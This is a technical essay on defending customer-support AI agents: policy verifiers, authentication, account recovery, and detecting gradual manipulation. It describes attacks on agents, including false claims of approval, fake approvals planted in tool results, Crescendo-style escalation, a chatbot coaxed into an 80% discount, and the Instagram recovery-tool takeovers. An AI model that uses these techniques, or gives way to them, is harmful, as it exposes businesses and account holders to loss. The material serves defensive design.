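PolicyGuard, which Kang and colleagues introduced in June 2026, leaves the policy in English and has a second model apply it. Whenever the agent proposes a tool call that would make a change, this verifier receives the call, the full policy, a checklist for the tool and the conversation so far. It marks each checklist item as met or not met, then passes the call or blocks it with a short message giving the agent's next step. It is instructed to rely only on values that tool results confirm. The main tests used the same model as agent and verifier, so a gain could not come from using a stronger model.

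The table gives PASS^4 on the 50 airline tasks of τ²-bench:

| Agent | No guard | ToolGuard | PolicyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.60 |

The agent should refuse the request in 24 of the tasks and change a booking in the other 26. With PolicyGuard, all three agents handled all 24 refusals correctly in all four tries, which accounts for 13 of the 15 tasks gained across the three models. PolicyGuard helped little with the legitimate changes, and GPT 5.4 reliably completed only five of the 26 with or without it. Individual models gained six, three and six tasks, not far above what chance produced in Palumbo and colleagues' experiment. But when Kang and colleagues pool the models, the overall improvement is statistically significant (p = 0.003).

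ToolGuard lowered two of the scores by blocking legitimate actions. With it, Sonnet reliably completed five of the 26 changes instead of 13, and Gemini three instead of six. Kang and colleagues blame the missing dialogue and ToolGuard's fixed error messages, which led agents to retry blindly. But GPT 5.4 wrote these guards for the experiment, and faulty rules like those Yu and colleagues found could have the same effect. The experiment can't separate these explanations. Palumbo and colleagues' rules, which are also deterministic, raised the average score on the same tasks, so deterministic rules don't have to block this many legitimate actions.

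Kang and colleagues tested whether the dialogue mattered by removing it from the input of a simpler verifier that had the policy but no checklist. This verifier let no change through in 104 runs of tasks that required one. With the dialogue restored, GPT 5.4 succeeded in 26% of the runs. The result partly follows from the verifier's instructions, which are to treat any required step it can't find as not done, since a customer's confirmation appears only in the dialogue. Still, it shows that a verifier for such a policy needs the dialogue to be useful.

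A cheaper alternative is to ask the agent to review its own call, using the same policy and checklist. GPT 5.4's score rose to 0.50 with this self-review and to 0.58 with the separate verifier.

PolicyGuard made almost no difference outside the airline tasks. With it, GPT 5.4 went from 68 to 69 reliably solved tasks out of 114 on retail, and from 8 to 9 out of 88 on the telecom tasks that required a refusal. Kang and colleagues present this as evidence that the method transfers, but a gain of one task in each domain is weak evidence. The verifier acts only when the agent proposes a change through a tool, so it can't correct an agent that gives a customer bad instructions for her phone. The telecom score is also surprisingly low. Palumbo and colleagues left telecom out of their own tests because the best published agents already pass more than 98% of its tasks. Something other than policy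 violations may have caused most of GPT 5.4's failures.

The verifier sometimes approved invalid actions and sometimes rejected valid ones. It once accepted the agent's claim that a customer's gift card could cover a $192 fare difference, when the balance was too low. In another case it approved a booking for a flight that did not exist on that date. Ordinary code in the booking function rejected both actions before they could change the database. The Gemini verifier also rejected a change that a customer had clearly confirmed, along with its payment, because she had not replied with the single word "yes". The generated checklist also had errors. It gave some passengers three free bags instead of four and left out the rule against changing cabin class after a flight in the reservation has departed.

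Verification also lengthened the average airline task, from 32 to 45 seconds with GPT 5.4 and from 68 to 112 seconds with Gemini. Using a smaller verifier, GPT 5.4-mini, removed nearly all of the delay for GPT 5.4 but reduced GPT 5.4's score from 0.58 to 0.52.

An operator can also train a guard model to check each action against the policy. *AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) used an attacker model to generate requests, ran the resulting tool calls to see what they did, and trained a guard on the results. Every violation in the data uses a tool the agent is allowed to call, so the guard has to examine the arguments and the context. Compared with putting the policy in the prompt, the guard rejected fewer legitimate requests and reduced the attack success rate by 40–44%, so more than half of the attacks that succeed against the prompt would still get through.

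### Persuading the verifier

A verifier that reads the conversation also reads the manipulation. Kang and colleagues tested this on the 24 airline tasks that require refusal, with GPT 5.4 as both agent and verifier. In one test the customer falsely claimed that a supervisor had approved the request, and in another that she had verified her identity and completed other steps earlier. A third put a false notice of approval into the results of two lookup tools. The table gives the share of tasks in which the agent refused correctly in all four tries:

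| Manipulation | No verifier | PolicyGuard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.750 | 1.000 |
| False supervisor approval | 0.750 | 0.875 |
| False claim of earlier verification | 0.708 | 0.958 |
| False approval in tool results | 0.667 | 0.917 |

Scores with PolicyGuard fell in all three tests, although Kang and colleagues describe its refusal accuracy as preserved. In the false-supervisor test, the agent failed at least once on each of three tasks it had handled perfectly before. PolicyGuard still did better than no verifier in every test, but its lead in the false-supervisor test was only three tasks out of 24.

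These attacks were also fairly easy. The researchers wrote each claim in advance and gave it to the simulated customer, whereas an attacker like CRAFT plans a false premise around the particular rule blocking it. The verifier's main protection is the instruction to trust only tool results, which a model can fail to follow, but a lookup in the approvals table doesn't depend on that instruction being followed.

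### What to put in code

Code should check any condition that the call's arguments and the system of record can determine. These conditions include the dates, amounts, totals and approvals in the shop's table, and ownership of the order once the shop has authenticated the customer. Using a verifier for them only adds errors, as the gift card case shows.

For conditions that depend on the dialogue, it helps to ask whether the customer has the authority to settle them. She decides whether she wants the refund, so saying yes meets that condition, and she gains nothing by lying. The shop can record her answer by showing her a button with the order number and the amount. Pressing it creates an entry that code can check against the call, which avoids both the keyword problem and the verifier that accepted only a bare "yes". Palumbo and colleagues do something similar in a demonstration where an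 agent may share details of an unreleased product only after a vice-president approves. The approval has to arrive as an event from outside the model, so a user can't substitute for it by rephrasing a request.

Code can't settle whether the lid arrived scratched, and a verifier can't really settle it either, because the customer's statement is evidence that she has a reason to give even if it's false. A model can judge whether the story is consistent, whether a photo matches the product and whether the agent asked the questions the policy requires. Some of those judgements will be wrong, so the shop should rely on them only where code already limits the loss. For a scratched lid, the shop risks at most $200. For a larger claim, the agent can collect the evidence and an employee can decide.

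Some published rules give the user's words more authority than a shop should give a customer's. In tests on AgentDojo, a benchmark of indirect prompt injection, Yu and colleagues' rules allowed payments to any account that the user had named or paid before. No money reached the attacker's account in 288 attacks. The rules worked because the attacker in these tests was not the user. They would not protect a shop from a manipulative customer, who could simply name the account to be paid.

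Other conditions concern the agent's own conduct, such as the airline's rule against offering compensation before a customer asks for it. Judging these requires reading the conversation. An occasional mistake usually does little harm, and a limit on compensation enforced in code can keep the harm small.

### Promises made in words

An agent can also do damage without calling a tool. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that PolicyGuard would not catch an agent that promised a refund in the chat and never issued it. Yu and colleagues exclude rules about what an agent may say from their system's scope.

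The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. The airline's chatbot told Moffatt that he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after travelling. He applied in time, with a death certificate, but Air Canada refused because its policy did not allow applications after travel. The airline offered him a $200 voucher, according to Tom's Guide's *Air Canada tried to claim it wasn't responsible*. It argued that the chatbot had linked to the correct policy and that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. The tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. The refund was 650.88 Canadian dollars, according to Manatt's *AI Gone Wild*.

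Moffatt got a wrong answer to an honest question, without any manipulation, and the tribunal held the company responsible for everything on its website. Lawyers at Pinsent Masons expect other courts to hold businesses responsible for the chatbots they deploy too, though a small-claims decision from one province doesn't bind those courts.

In February 2026, a British shop owner described on Reddit a case closer to manipulation, which Hinojosa summarises in *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, a post for a law journal at Syracuse University. Over about an hour, a customer persuaded the shop's chatbot to offer a discount and then raise it to 80%, and the bot produced a code. The checkout rejected the code, so the customer paid a deposit on an order worth thousands of pounds and wrote the code in the order's comments. The owner cancelled the order and refunded the deposit.

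dev.ua's *A shopper in Britain convinced an AI assistant* adds that, according to the owner, the customer first got the bot to show off its skill with percentages on an imaginary order and pretended to be impressed. He later threatened to sue. Both reports rest on the owner's own post, and neither includes the customer's version or the chat itself.

If the account is accurate, the checkout worked as it should. The chatbot couldn't create a discount, so the code was just a string of characters that the system didn't recognise. Only the system should be able to create a valid offer. The example shop is worse off than the British shop because it has a tool for discount codes and no rule about them. It should replace the tool, which accepts any percentage, with one that accepts only the name of an offer from a list that employees have approved. The new tool checks whether the customer qualifies,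 creates the code, and stores it with the customer's name, the value and an expiry date. The checkout accepts only codes stored this way. The software can then display the offer in a fixed message filled in from the database, so the model never has to state the terms.

Employees have to follow the same rule. Otherwise a customer can copy an invented code into a comments field, as this one did, and hope that whoever packs the order honours it.

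This protects the shop's money but doesn't settle what it owes a customer who believed the agent. Hinojosa argues that courts should apply the doctrine of apparent authority, under which a business is bound when its own conduct leads a reasonable customer to think its representative can make a deal. She thinks a standard disclaimer should not change that, and Air Canada was held liable even though it had linked to the correct policy. A customer who spent an hour trying to persuade a bot has a weaker claim to reasonable reliance, and Hinojosa treats the British case as the easier one to resolve. More of the legal risk probably comes from honest customers. Moneywise describes a Utah homeowner who asked a warranty company's chatbot for the maximum payout of $3,000 on a broken air conditioner. The bot agreed in writing, but the company never paid.

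The shop can reduce such promises by checking messages before sending them. A simple program can look for percentages, sums of money and anything resembling a discount code, and hold back a message that doesn't match a record. It would catch "80% off" but miss "don't worry, you'll get your money back". A verifier could sometimes catch that too. Palumbo and colleagues used a model in this way to check a scheduling assistant's replies for private details, and warn that every case it misses is a breach.

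Some promises will still get through, so Manatt advises companies to have a formal procedure for when a chatbot's statement differs from the official policy. In the shop, an employee could compare the transcript with the recorded offers. Honouring a mistaken $15 credit for someone who asked an ordinary question is cheap, and probably wise after *Moffatt*. The employee can refuse an 80% discount that a customer spent an hour coaxing from the chatbot, and should return any deposit promptly, as the British owner says he did.

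## Making sensitive actions depend on authentication

The refund check blocks a request unless the order belongs to the authenticated customer, so it is only as reliable as the authentication. If a stranger takes over a customer's account by getting the agent to change the email address on it, the stranger will pass the check as the owner of that customer's orders. Something similar happened at Instagram in spring 2026. Meta's letters to US state attorneys general describe the case in more detail than the early news reports.

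### The Instagram takeovers

Meta ran an AI-assisted tool called High Touch Support for people locked out of their Instagram accounts. A user could ask it to send a password reset link to an email address they provided. According to Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general dated 5 June, the system did not properly check that this address matched the one on the account, so it sent links to addresses that had never belonged to the account. A stranger could then set a new password and log in, unless the owner had turned on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof, such as a code from a phone.

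The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) list 20,225 people affected, 30 of them in Maine. They date the breach to 17 April 2026 and Meta's discovery of it to 31 May, 44 days later. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026), citing the news site 404 Media, reports that Telegram users had been discussing the weakness since March.

The total probably includes some accounts that nobody stole. In Nebraska, Meta counted 37 users who had no second factor, whose passwords someone had reset through the tool, and whose accounts an unauthorised person had probably entered. Meta calls this an upper bound because the owners may have requested some of the resets. The Decoder's *Instagram AI chatbot breach may have affected over to 20,000 accounts* (2026) reports that Meta also calls the national figure an upper bound, although the article also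 says "at least 20,225". Android Authority's *Hackers used Meta AI to expose over 34,000 Instagram accounts* (2026) gives a higher number, which may include accounts that were reset but never entered.

On the day it discovered the problem, Meta turned off the tool, cancelled the outstanding links and required affected users to authenticate again. Meta told users in its *Notice of security incident* (2026), dated 12 June, that it had fixed the bug and that the intruder might also have reached Facebook and Threads accounts linked to theirs.

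If Meta logged where reset links were sent, it could have shortened those 44 days by checking daily for links sent to addresses not on file. There should never be any, so the check would have revealed the problem almost immediately.

### Disagreements about what went wrong

Early on, The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* claimed that the attackers bypassed two-factor authentication entirely, and MacRumors' *Meta AI Support Bot Helped Hackers Hijack Instagram Accounts* (2026) said they appeared to have done so in some cases. The evidence now favours Meta's account. According to Krebs on Security (2026), the hackers who published a video of the method said it failed on every account with a second factor, and they had little reason to understate their success. Engadget corrected its article on 10 June to say that attackers had sent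 resets to protected accounts but had not got into them. Owners may have mistaken these unexpected resets for break-ins, which could explain the confusion.

The second factor protected these accounts because the tool could replace a password but not remove the second factor. A shop should keep those two permissions separate in its own recovery process.

Android Authority's *Instagram accounts continue to be hacked* relayed claims that attacks continued after the fix because Meta had removed only a button and left the function behind it reachable. The claims are unconfirmed, and Meta's letter contradicts them. But they describe a common kind of mistake, which is to hide a button without blocking other ways to reach the function.

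Accounts also disagree about whether the chatbot itself failed. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* presented the takeovers as requests that the bot granted, and Whittaker (2026), in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, wrote that hackers repeatedly tricked the chatbot. Meta says the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended" and blames a bug in a separate code path. Meta has an obvious interest in calling this an ordinary bug instead of a failure of its AI product.

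But the published video fits Meta's explanation fairly well. The attacker said an account was his, gave his own email address and received a code there. TechCrunch confirmed that the code reached the mailbox shown in the video, according to The Next Web's *Hackers hijacked Instagram accounts by asking Meta’s own AI chatbot*. The attacker used no long argument or emotional pressure. Willison (2026), in *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, says this hardly counts as prompt injection and advises operators not to let a support bot hand over an account in one step.

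Under either explanation, someone building an agent needs the same fix. The server has to compare the address with the one on file before it sends anything. If Meta let the model decide whether a user owned the account, that decision belongs in code, because an owner and a thief can write exactly the same message. If the decision was already in code, the code lacked this comparison, and a stricter model might have refused some thieves without fixing it. Meta promised to add the check before relaunching the tool.

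### The confused deputy

Security engineers call this kind of failure a confused deputy. The program has authority that its user lacks, and the user induces it to use that authority for him. The name comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare had a compiler that recorded statistics in a protected directory, so the operating system allowed it to write to any file there. Users could also name a file for the compiler's debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

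Hardy argues that the compiler's code for writing output was correct until the company gave the compiler access to the directory. Making the compiler reject the billing file's name would not have been enough, because the directory held other sensitive files and would later hold more. The engineers first let the compiler state whether it was using its own authority or the user's, but some of their programs soon needed more than two authorities.

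Hardy's solution was a capability, a token that identifies a file and gives permission to write to it. Users would give the compiler a capability for their output file instead of the file's name. A user without permission to write to the billing file would not have a capability for it, so they could not give one to the compiler.

Instagram's recovery tool could send a reset link for any account. The person in the chat had no authority over the account but could name it and supply an address, and the system then used its own authority to send the link. *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a blog post by the security company Semgrep, predicts that AI agents will create many more confused deputies and also recommends capabilities. A support agent is especially easy to confuse because its operator's instructions and its customer's claims reach the model in the same stream of text. When it acts for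 a customer, it should therefore have only that customer's authority.

### An email change, step by step

Suppose the model fills in both the account number and the new address when it calls the shop's current email tool. Anyone who convinces the model that he owns an account can then take it over. A safer design starts by authenticating the customer before she writes her first message.

The customer logs in on the shop's ordinary login page, and the server binds the chat session to her account. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), written for US federal agencies, describe how to do this, and a shop can use them as a checklist. The server creates a random secret of at least 64 bits in direct response to the login, and the customer's browser sends it with each message. No intermediary may have access to the secret, and the model doesn't need to see it. Visitors who haven't logged in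 can still ask about the return policy, but the software gives the agent no account tools in their sessions.

The server, not the model, then supplies the account number whenever the agent uses one of these tools. Even if a customer claims to be someone else or to work for the shop, the tool will open only her own account. The same rule should apply to order lookups, because otherwise a customer could talk the agent into revealing a stranger's address.

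A logged-in session is not enough for an email change, since someone else may have picked up the customer's unlocked phone. The shop therefore requires step-up authentication, a fresh, stronger proof of identity just before a sensitive action. When the customer asks for the change, the agent calls a tool that takes no arguments and opens a form outside the conversation. She enters the new address there and proves her identity again, perhaps with her password and a one-time code, or with a passkey, a cryptographic key on her device that works only with the shop's real website. NIST recommends letting users update the addresses for account notices after two-factor authentication, or after a weaker login if their account supports nothing stronger.

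The separate form keeps passwords and codes out of the transcript. A customer also can't persuade the agent that a code was correct, because the agent never checks codes. If the shop never asks for codes in a chat, customers have more reason to be suspicious when a fake support agent does.

The form should show the exact change and have a button for approving it. NIST treats authentication as showing intent only if the user responds deliberately. A face scan alone may not meet that requirement, because a phone's front camera can capture the owner's face while she is using the phone for something else.

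Entering a one-time code proves only that a person can read messages sent to a particular address or phone number. In the Instagram takeovers, the code went to an address the attacker had just supplied, so entering it proved only that he controlled that address. The shop's server should choose the destination for the step-up code from the contact details already on file, and neither the model nor the customer should be able to enter another. The server should also ignore details added in the last few days, because an intruder could otherwise add his own phone number and use it to approve the email change.

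The shop sends a second code to the new address to check that the customer typed it correctly and can read mail there. This code doesn't show who owns the account. NIST requires this kind of address check before a service starts using a new address for account recovery.

Codes also need a limit on wrong guesses. A six-digit code has a million possible values, so a stranger with five guesses has a 1 in 200,000 chance of finding it, while one with unlimited guesses will eventually succeed. Text messages and phone calls are a relatively weak way to send codes, and NIST requires services that use them for authentication to offer at least one alternative. They are still much better than nothing. According to Krebs on Security, a code sent by text message would probably have blocked the Instagram attack.

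Once the customer has confirmed the new address and passed step-up authentication, the server creates an approval token. This is a record with a random identifier that allows one particular action, once, until it expires. In pseudocode:

```
when the agent calls open_email_form():
    account = the account bound to this session
    block if there is no such account
    show the form for account

when the customer submits new_address:
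    block unless the code sent to new_address is correct
    block unless she passes step-up authentication
    create token: account, "change email", new_address,
                  expires in 10 minutes, unused

change_email(token), called by the form and never by the model:
    in a single database transaction:
        block if token is missing, used or expired
        contacts = every contact detail on file
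        save token.new_address for token.account
        mark token as used
    send a notice to contacts
```

The step-up check comes last because an email can take a while to arrive, and the proof of identity should be fresh when the address changes. NIST similarly requires that a code linking a new device to an account work only once and for at most 10 minutes.

The token resembles Hardy's capability because it identifies an action and permits it. But anyone who holds a pure capability can use it, which is a risk here because people copy and forward text from chats. The shop's token therefore also names the account, and the server should accept it only in the session that created it.

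Tokens are even more useful when a person approves an action and the agent carries it out later. If a manager approves a $350 refund in the shop's approval system, the token covers only one $350 refund on that order and expires at a set time, such as the following evening.

The last step in the pseudocode sends the notice. NIST requires services to support at least two notification addresses per account, to send notices to all of them except postal ones, and to explain what to do if the recipient did not make the change. The server reads the list of notification addresses before saving the new address because otherwise the notice could go only to the intruder.

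In this design, the agent can explain the process, open the form and report the result. Even if someone completely persuades the agent, the form still asks them for proof of identity.

### The customer who cannot log in

Meta's tool was for people who couldn't log in, which is a harder problem. The agent can't act with a locked-out customer's authority, so the shop has to use its own to let her back in. It therefore needs evidence that she owns the account, and a thief will try to fake whatever evidence it accepts. Engadget reports that Meta's tool appears to have relied on the user's location, which attackers faked.

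NIST distinguishes real account recovery from easier cases. A customer who has forgotten her password but still has her passkey can log in with it and set a new password. Recovery begins when she no longer controls the means of authentication her account requires. The guidelines' fourth revision, which changed the rules on recovery according to NIST's *Change Log*, recognises four general methods:

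| Method | How it works | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Saved recovery code | The customer receives a code when she opens the account and keeps it offline | At least 64 random bits; the service replaces it after use |
| Issued recovery code | The service sends a code to an address she registered earlier | Valid for 10 minutes by text or phone call, 24 hours by email, and 21 days by post within the contiguous US |
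| Recovery contact | The service sends a code to a trusted person she named earlier | May stay valid 24 hours longer |
| Repeated identity check | The service repeats part of the identity check it made at the start | Only for accounts that began with one |

To recover an account that normally uses two factors, the customer needs two recovery codes obtained by different methods, one recovery code and one factor that still works, or a repeated identity check. This prevents a thief who has broken into the customer's mailbox from using recovery to get around the second factor.

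All four methods depend on something the customer or the service did in advance, so the shop should offer saved codes and a second contact address when the customer opens her account. Most shops don't check a customer's identity at that point, and for such accounts NIST requires one of the three kinds of code. A passport shows that its holder is called Anna Schmidt, but not whether she is the Anna Schmidt who opened the account.

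Some customers will have lost access to both their phone and their email and never saved a recovery code. NIST also allows a service to offer its own recovery method, such as contact with a representative, if it analyses the risk and documents the method. The shop could have the agent collect the request and hand it to an employee, who looks for evidence that a thief would struggle to obtain. The employee could, for example, post a code to the billing address if it has been on the account for a long time. A delivery address is weaker evidence, because the customer may once have sent a gift there.

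Ian Goldin, a threat researcher quoted by Krebs on Security, points out that people also talk human support staff into granting access, although The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* claims that a human agent would have verified the caller's identity. The employee therefore needs a written procedure and a tool that won't restore access until the required evidence is on record. For valuable accounts, the shop can require a second employee's approval.

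Before it restores access, the shop should also send a notice to the old address and every other contact on file, then wait to give the real owner time to object. If she has a 50% chance of reading her messages on any given day, the chance that she misses the notice for three days is one in eight, and for seven days it is less than 1%. A notice without a delay protects her much less. Security researcher Jane Wong, whose account was among those taken over, noticed reset attempts throughout the day, according to The Next Web, but someone still changed her password without her knowledge.

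Waiting periods do not always protect the account's owner. If the old mailbox no longer exists and the shop has no other contact, nobody receives the notice. A thief who already controls the account can also object when the real owner tries to recover it. An objection should therefore freeze the account and send the case to an employee, rather than settle it in favour of whoever objected.

For some accounts, the best answer is to refuse recovery. IDPro, an association for digital identity professionals, describes a trade-off between privacy, security and continued access. It gives the example of Reddit, where a user who has lost the password, the second-factor devices and the backup codes loses the account for good. A shop can be this strict because a customer who loses her account can open a new one, and an employee who has checked the payment details can help with an order still on its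 way. The same rule would be harsh for an Instagram user with years of photos and messages.

A user who is locked out of her account still needs some way to get help. Users who had lost their Instagram accounts told 404 Media that they had no way to reach a human. Krebs on Security quotes a security blog that says recovering a locked account could take weeks in an automated ticketing system, and suggests that Meta introduced the assistant to reduce this friction. A strict recovery process with nobody to contact creates pressure to build a shortcut.

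### Honest identities, dishonest requests

Authentication shows who is making a request, but the policy may still forbid it. A working token check would have stopped CRAFT's retail attacks but made little difference to its airline attacks, in which travellers sought forbidden changes to their own bookings. A shop customer can pass step-up authentication and still lie about a delivery date, so the refund function's other checks remain necessary.

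A correct login can also come from the wrong person. Someone may share a password with a relative, or read a code aloud to a caller who claims to be from the shop. NIST warns that attackers may use this kind of trick to get the codes that link new devices. A passkey resists the trick better because its owner has no code to read aloud.

Each added step also takes honest customers time. Suppose step-up authentication takes one minute and the shop handles 10,000 email changes a year. Customers then spend about 167 hours a year on it, which seems reasonable for protecting their accounts. If the shop required it in all of its 500,000 conversations, the total would be over 8,300 hours, mostly for questions about parcels. If 1% of customers failed the check, 5,000 people a year would need help instead of 100.

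Asking too often can weaken security as well. NIST prefers sessions to repeated requests for credentials because people who find constant requests tiresome look for workarounds. The shop can match the proof to what a thief would gain:

| Request | Proof required |
|---|---|
| A question about the return policy | None |
| Order details, or a refund up to $200 to the original card | A logged-in session |
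| A refund over $200 | A logged-in session and an employee's approval token |
| A change of email address | Step-up authentication, with notices to all contacts on file |
| Access for a customer who cannot log in | Recovery codes, or an employee's check after a waiting period |

Smaller refunds need no extra authentication step, since a thief who has taken over a customer's session could at most send the customer's own money back to her.

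## Detecting gradual movement toward a restricted action

Some decisions, such as whether a kettle arrived cracked, still depend on the agent's judgement of the conversation. A customer can influence that judgement over several messages, even if no message looks wrong on its own.

Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, define the problem formally. Suppose a filter gives each turn t a risk score g(t) from that turn alone and blocks any turn that scores τ or more. The filter misses a conversation that ends in a policy violation if

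g(t) < τ for every turn t.

A detector that also uses the earlier turns can still catch the conversation if its own score, G(t | earlier turns), ever reaches a limit θ. The definition covers only conversations whose history contains evidence of the problem. A customer who tells one plausible lie and sticks to it may leave no such evidence.

### Crescendo

Much of the research on this problem started with Crescendo, an attack that Russinovich, Salem and Eldan at Microsoft described in *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (2024). The attacker begins with a general question about a subject. Each later message refers to the model's last reply and asks for a little more, so it reads like an ordinary follow-up. Russinovich and colleagues report high success rates on every model they tested, including ChatGPT and several versions of Gemini and Llama. They also built a tool that automates the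 attack.

Crescendo is used to elicit forbidden text, but a customer can use the same gradual approach on a support agent. She might ask which exceptions the shop makes, then ask whether one could apply to her, and then ask for a refund.

Microsoft responded by updating the software behind its Copilot assistants. According to SC Media, the defences included a filter that examines the pattern of a conversation and a separate model that checks inputs and outputs for hostile content.

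Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, studied the internal representations of two versions of Llama 3 8B to look for the reason multi-turn jailbreaks work. One version had extra training, called circuit breakers, to interrupt harmful answers. Automated Crescendo attacks succeeded in 54.2% of attempts against this version, compared with an average of 3.8% for single-message attacks in its developers' earlier tests.

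The researchers then trained a small classifier on the numbers that the model computes internally for each token (a word or piece of a word). In single exchanges, it distinguished harmful answers from harmless ones with over 99% accuracy. Next they took the final, harmful answer from a successful Crescendo conversation and gave the model that same answer with varying numbers of the preceding exchanges. As they added more of the conversation, the classifier generally labelled fewer of the answer's tokens as harmful, and in most cases adding a single earlier exchange caused a sharp drop. When they replaced the conversation with a direct request for the same thing, the share of tokens labelled harmful rose again.

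This analysis covers only five attacks, and Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier may have picked up some difference other than harmfulness. If the result holds more widely, a verifier that reads the whole conversation before judging the last request could also be misled, because it receives the same context that made the request look ordinary to the agent.

Long conversations also give an attacker more attempts. Corll (2026), in *Peak + Accumulation*, cites research by Yang and colleagues in which multi-turn attacks worked about as well as retrying a single-message attack. The success rate after k attempts followed the curve

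S(k) = A − B·e^(−ck),

which rises quickly at first and then levels off at A. If retrying explains most successes, a defender should mainly look for persistence. If the context does more of the work, the direction of the conversation matters more. Both probably contribute, and the experiments in which a small agreement made a model likelier to grant the next request support the second explanation.

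### Signs of escalation

The shop can look for denied tool calls, requests repeated or reworded after a refusal, new claims of authority, and questions about the policy's limits. How much to trust each sign depends mostly on the source of the evidence.

Denied tool calls are the most reliable sign of escalation, because code creates the record and a customer can't change it by rephrasing. A denial means either the customer persuaded the agent to try something forbidden or the agent made a mistake. Agents sometimes retry a blocked call on their own, so the shop should count the customer's requests that led to a denial instead of every denial.

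*RATION* (2026) describes a monitor that keeps running totals of an agent's tool calls and the amounts involved, excluding blocked calls. This makes sense for a spending limit, since blocked calls move no money, but a shop that copies the design needs to count denials separately. A denial occurs only after the agent has given in, and none occurs if the customer only wants the agent to promise something.

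A repeated request after a refusal is nearly as useful a signal, provided the software records which action the agent refused and why. It can then match a later request for the same action even if the customer words it differently. Honest customers also ask twice, often because the first answer was unclear, so a fourth request is much stronger evidence of manipulation than a second.

Comparing the wording of messages takes less computation to find repetition. Corll's filter splits each message into overlapping runs of three words. For each pair of consecutive customer messages, it divides the number of runs they share by the number of distinct runs across the two. If the result exceeds 0.5 for three pairs in a row, the filter treats the messages as retries. This catches a customer who keeps sending the same text with small edits, but not one who rewords it thoroughly. The filter also ignores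 messages shorter than 20 tokens, which would include many in a support chat.

A claim of authority is little evidence of manipulation by itself, because a customer with a manager's real approval would make the same claim. It is more suspicious if the system of record contains no such approval, and more so if the customer first mentions the approval after a refusal. Questions about the policy's limits are the weakest sign, because most people who ask how long they have to return a kettle just want to return it.

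Mishra and colleagues tried three broader signals: how far the conversation had moved from its opening topic, how much sensitive information it had accumulated, and whether the assistant was refusing less often than before. They measured performance with the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless conversation. A fixed weighted average of the three signals reached an AUC of only about 0.60, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

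For a shop, topic changes are probably a weak sign of manipulation, since an honest customer may ask about a delivery, then a refund, then her address. Reversed refusals are a more promising sign. If an agent refuses a request and later grants it even though the records haven't changed, it may well have given in to pressure.

### Adding up the evidence

One sign rarely proves anything, so a detector has to combine them. A standard method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which engineers use to notice when a series of measurements has shifted. It starts at zero and updates after each message:

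S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + r_t − k)

Here r_t is the risk score of message t, and k is an allowance for the risk that ordinary messages carry. Suppose the shop requires a photo before refunding a damaged item, sets k at 0.3 and raises an alarm at 0.8:

| Turn | What the customer does | r_t | S_t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks how to return a kettle | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | Asks when the shop makes exceptions to the photo rule | 0.3 | 0 |
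| 3 | Says the kettle is cracked and asks for a refund without a photo | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 4 | Rewords the request after a refusal | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 5 | Claims that a manager has approved it | 0.6 | 0.8 |

The alarm goes off at turn 5, when the score reaches the limit of 0.8 (0.5 + 0.6 − 0.3). This requires the software to raise the alarm at the limit, not only above it. A filter that blocks individual messages scoring 0.7 or more would let all five through.

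The same score can also be written without reference to the previous turn:

S_t = max(0, the largest value of Σ (r_i − k) from i = j to t, over all starting points j)

The score is the largest total of excess risk over any unbroken run of messages that ends with the current one. Harmless messages at the start don't lower it. If the customer had first sent ten messages with a risk of zero, the score would still reach 0.8 at the end, while the average risk per message would fall from 0.42 to 0.14. Corll proves a related weakness of averages, which is that they don't rise when every message carries the same risk, even if later messages get more weight. If every message scores 0.5, the average stays at 0.5 however many messages there are, so it never reaches a limit of 0.7.

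The allowance keeps long, honest conversations from raising alarms. If honest messages scored 0.2 each, a plain running total would reach 0.8 after four of them, whereas the cumulative score would stay at zero. But a patient attacker can exploit the allowance, because messages that score 0.3 or less never raise the cumulative score. Two messages of small talk after turn 4 would also have brought the score back to zero, and the claim about the manager would then have raised it only to 0.3. The shop should therefore keep a separate count of refusals and denied calls that doesn't fall during small talk.

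Corll uses a different formula inspired by CUSUM. It starts with the highest score of any message and adds at most 0.45, depending on the share of messages that match a suspicious pattern. It adds more when the messages match several kinds of pattern, when scores rise and when the user retries a nearly identical message. The scores come from fixed text patterns, so the filter needs no language model. The formula suits a system in which ordinary messages score exactly zero. With the kettle scores, it would block the customer at turn 2, because both messages score above zero and 0.3 + 0.45 exceeds Corll's limit of 0.7.

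In a test on 10,654 conversations, the filter caught 90.8% of the 588 attacks and wrongly flagged 1.20% of the harmless conversations. But Corll had assembled 579 of the attacks from sentences in a collection of known attack prompts, which tend to contain the kind of phrases the patterns look for. The filter caught no attacks in two other datasets, one of Crescendo-style attacks and one of social engineering. Of the 54 attacks it missed in the main test, 39 used only claims of someone else's approval or only probing questions. Both are among the most likely tactics in a shop.

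### Detectors that learn from examples

A trained model can supply the risk scores or classify the conversation directly. Studies of such models usually report recall, the share of attacks that the detector flags, and precision, the share of flagged conversations that really are attacks. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

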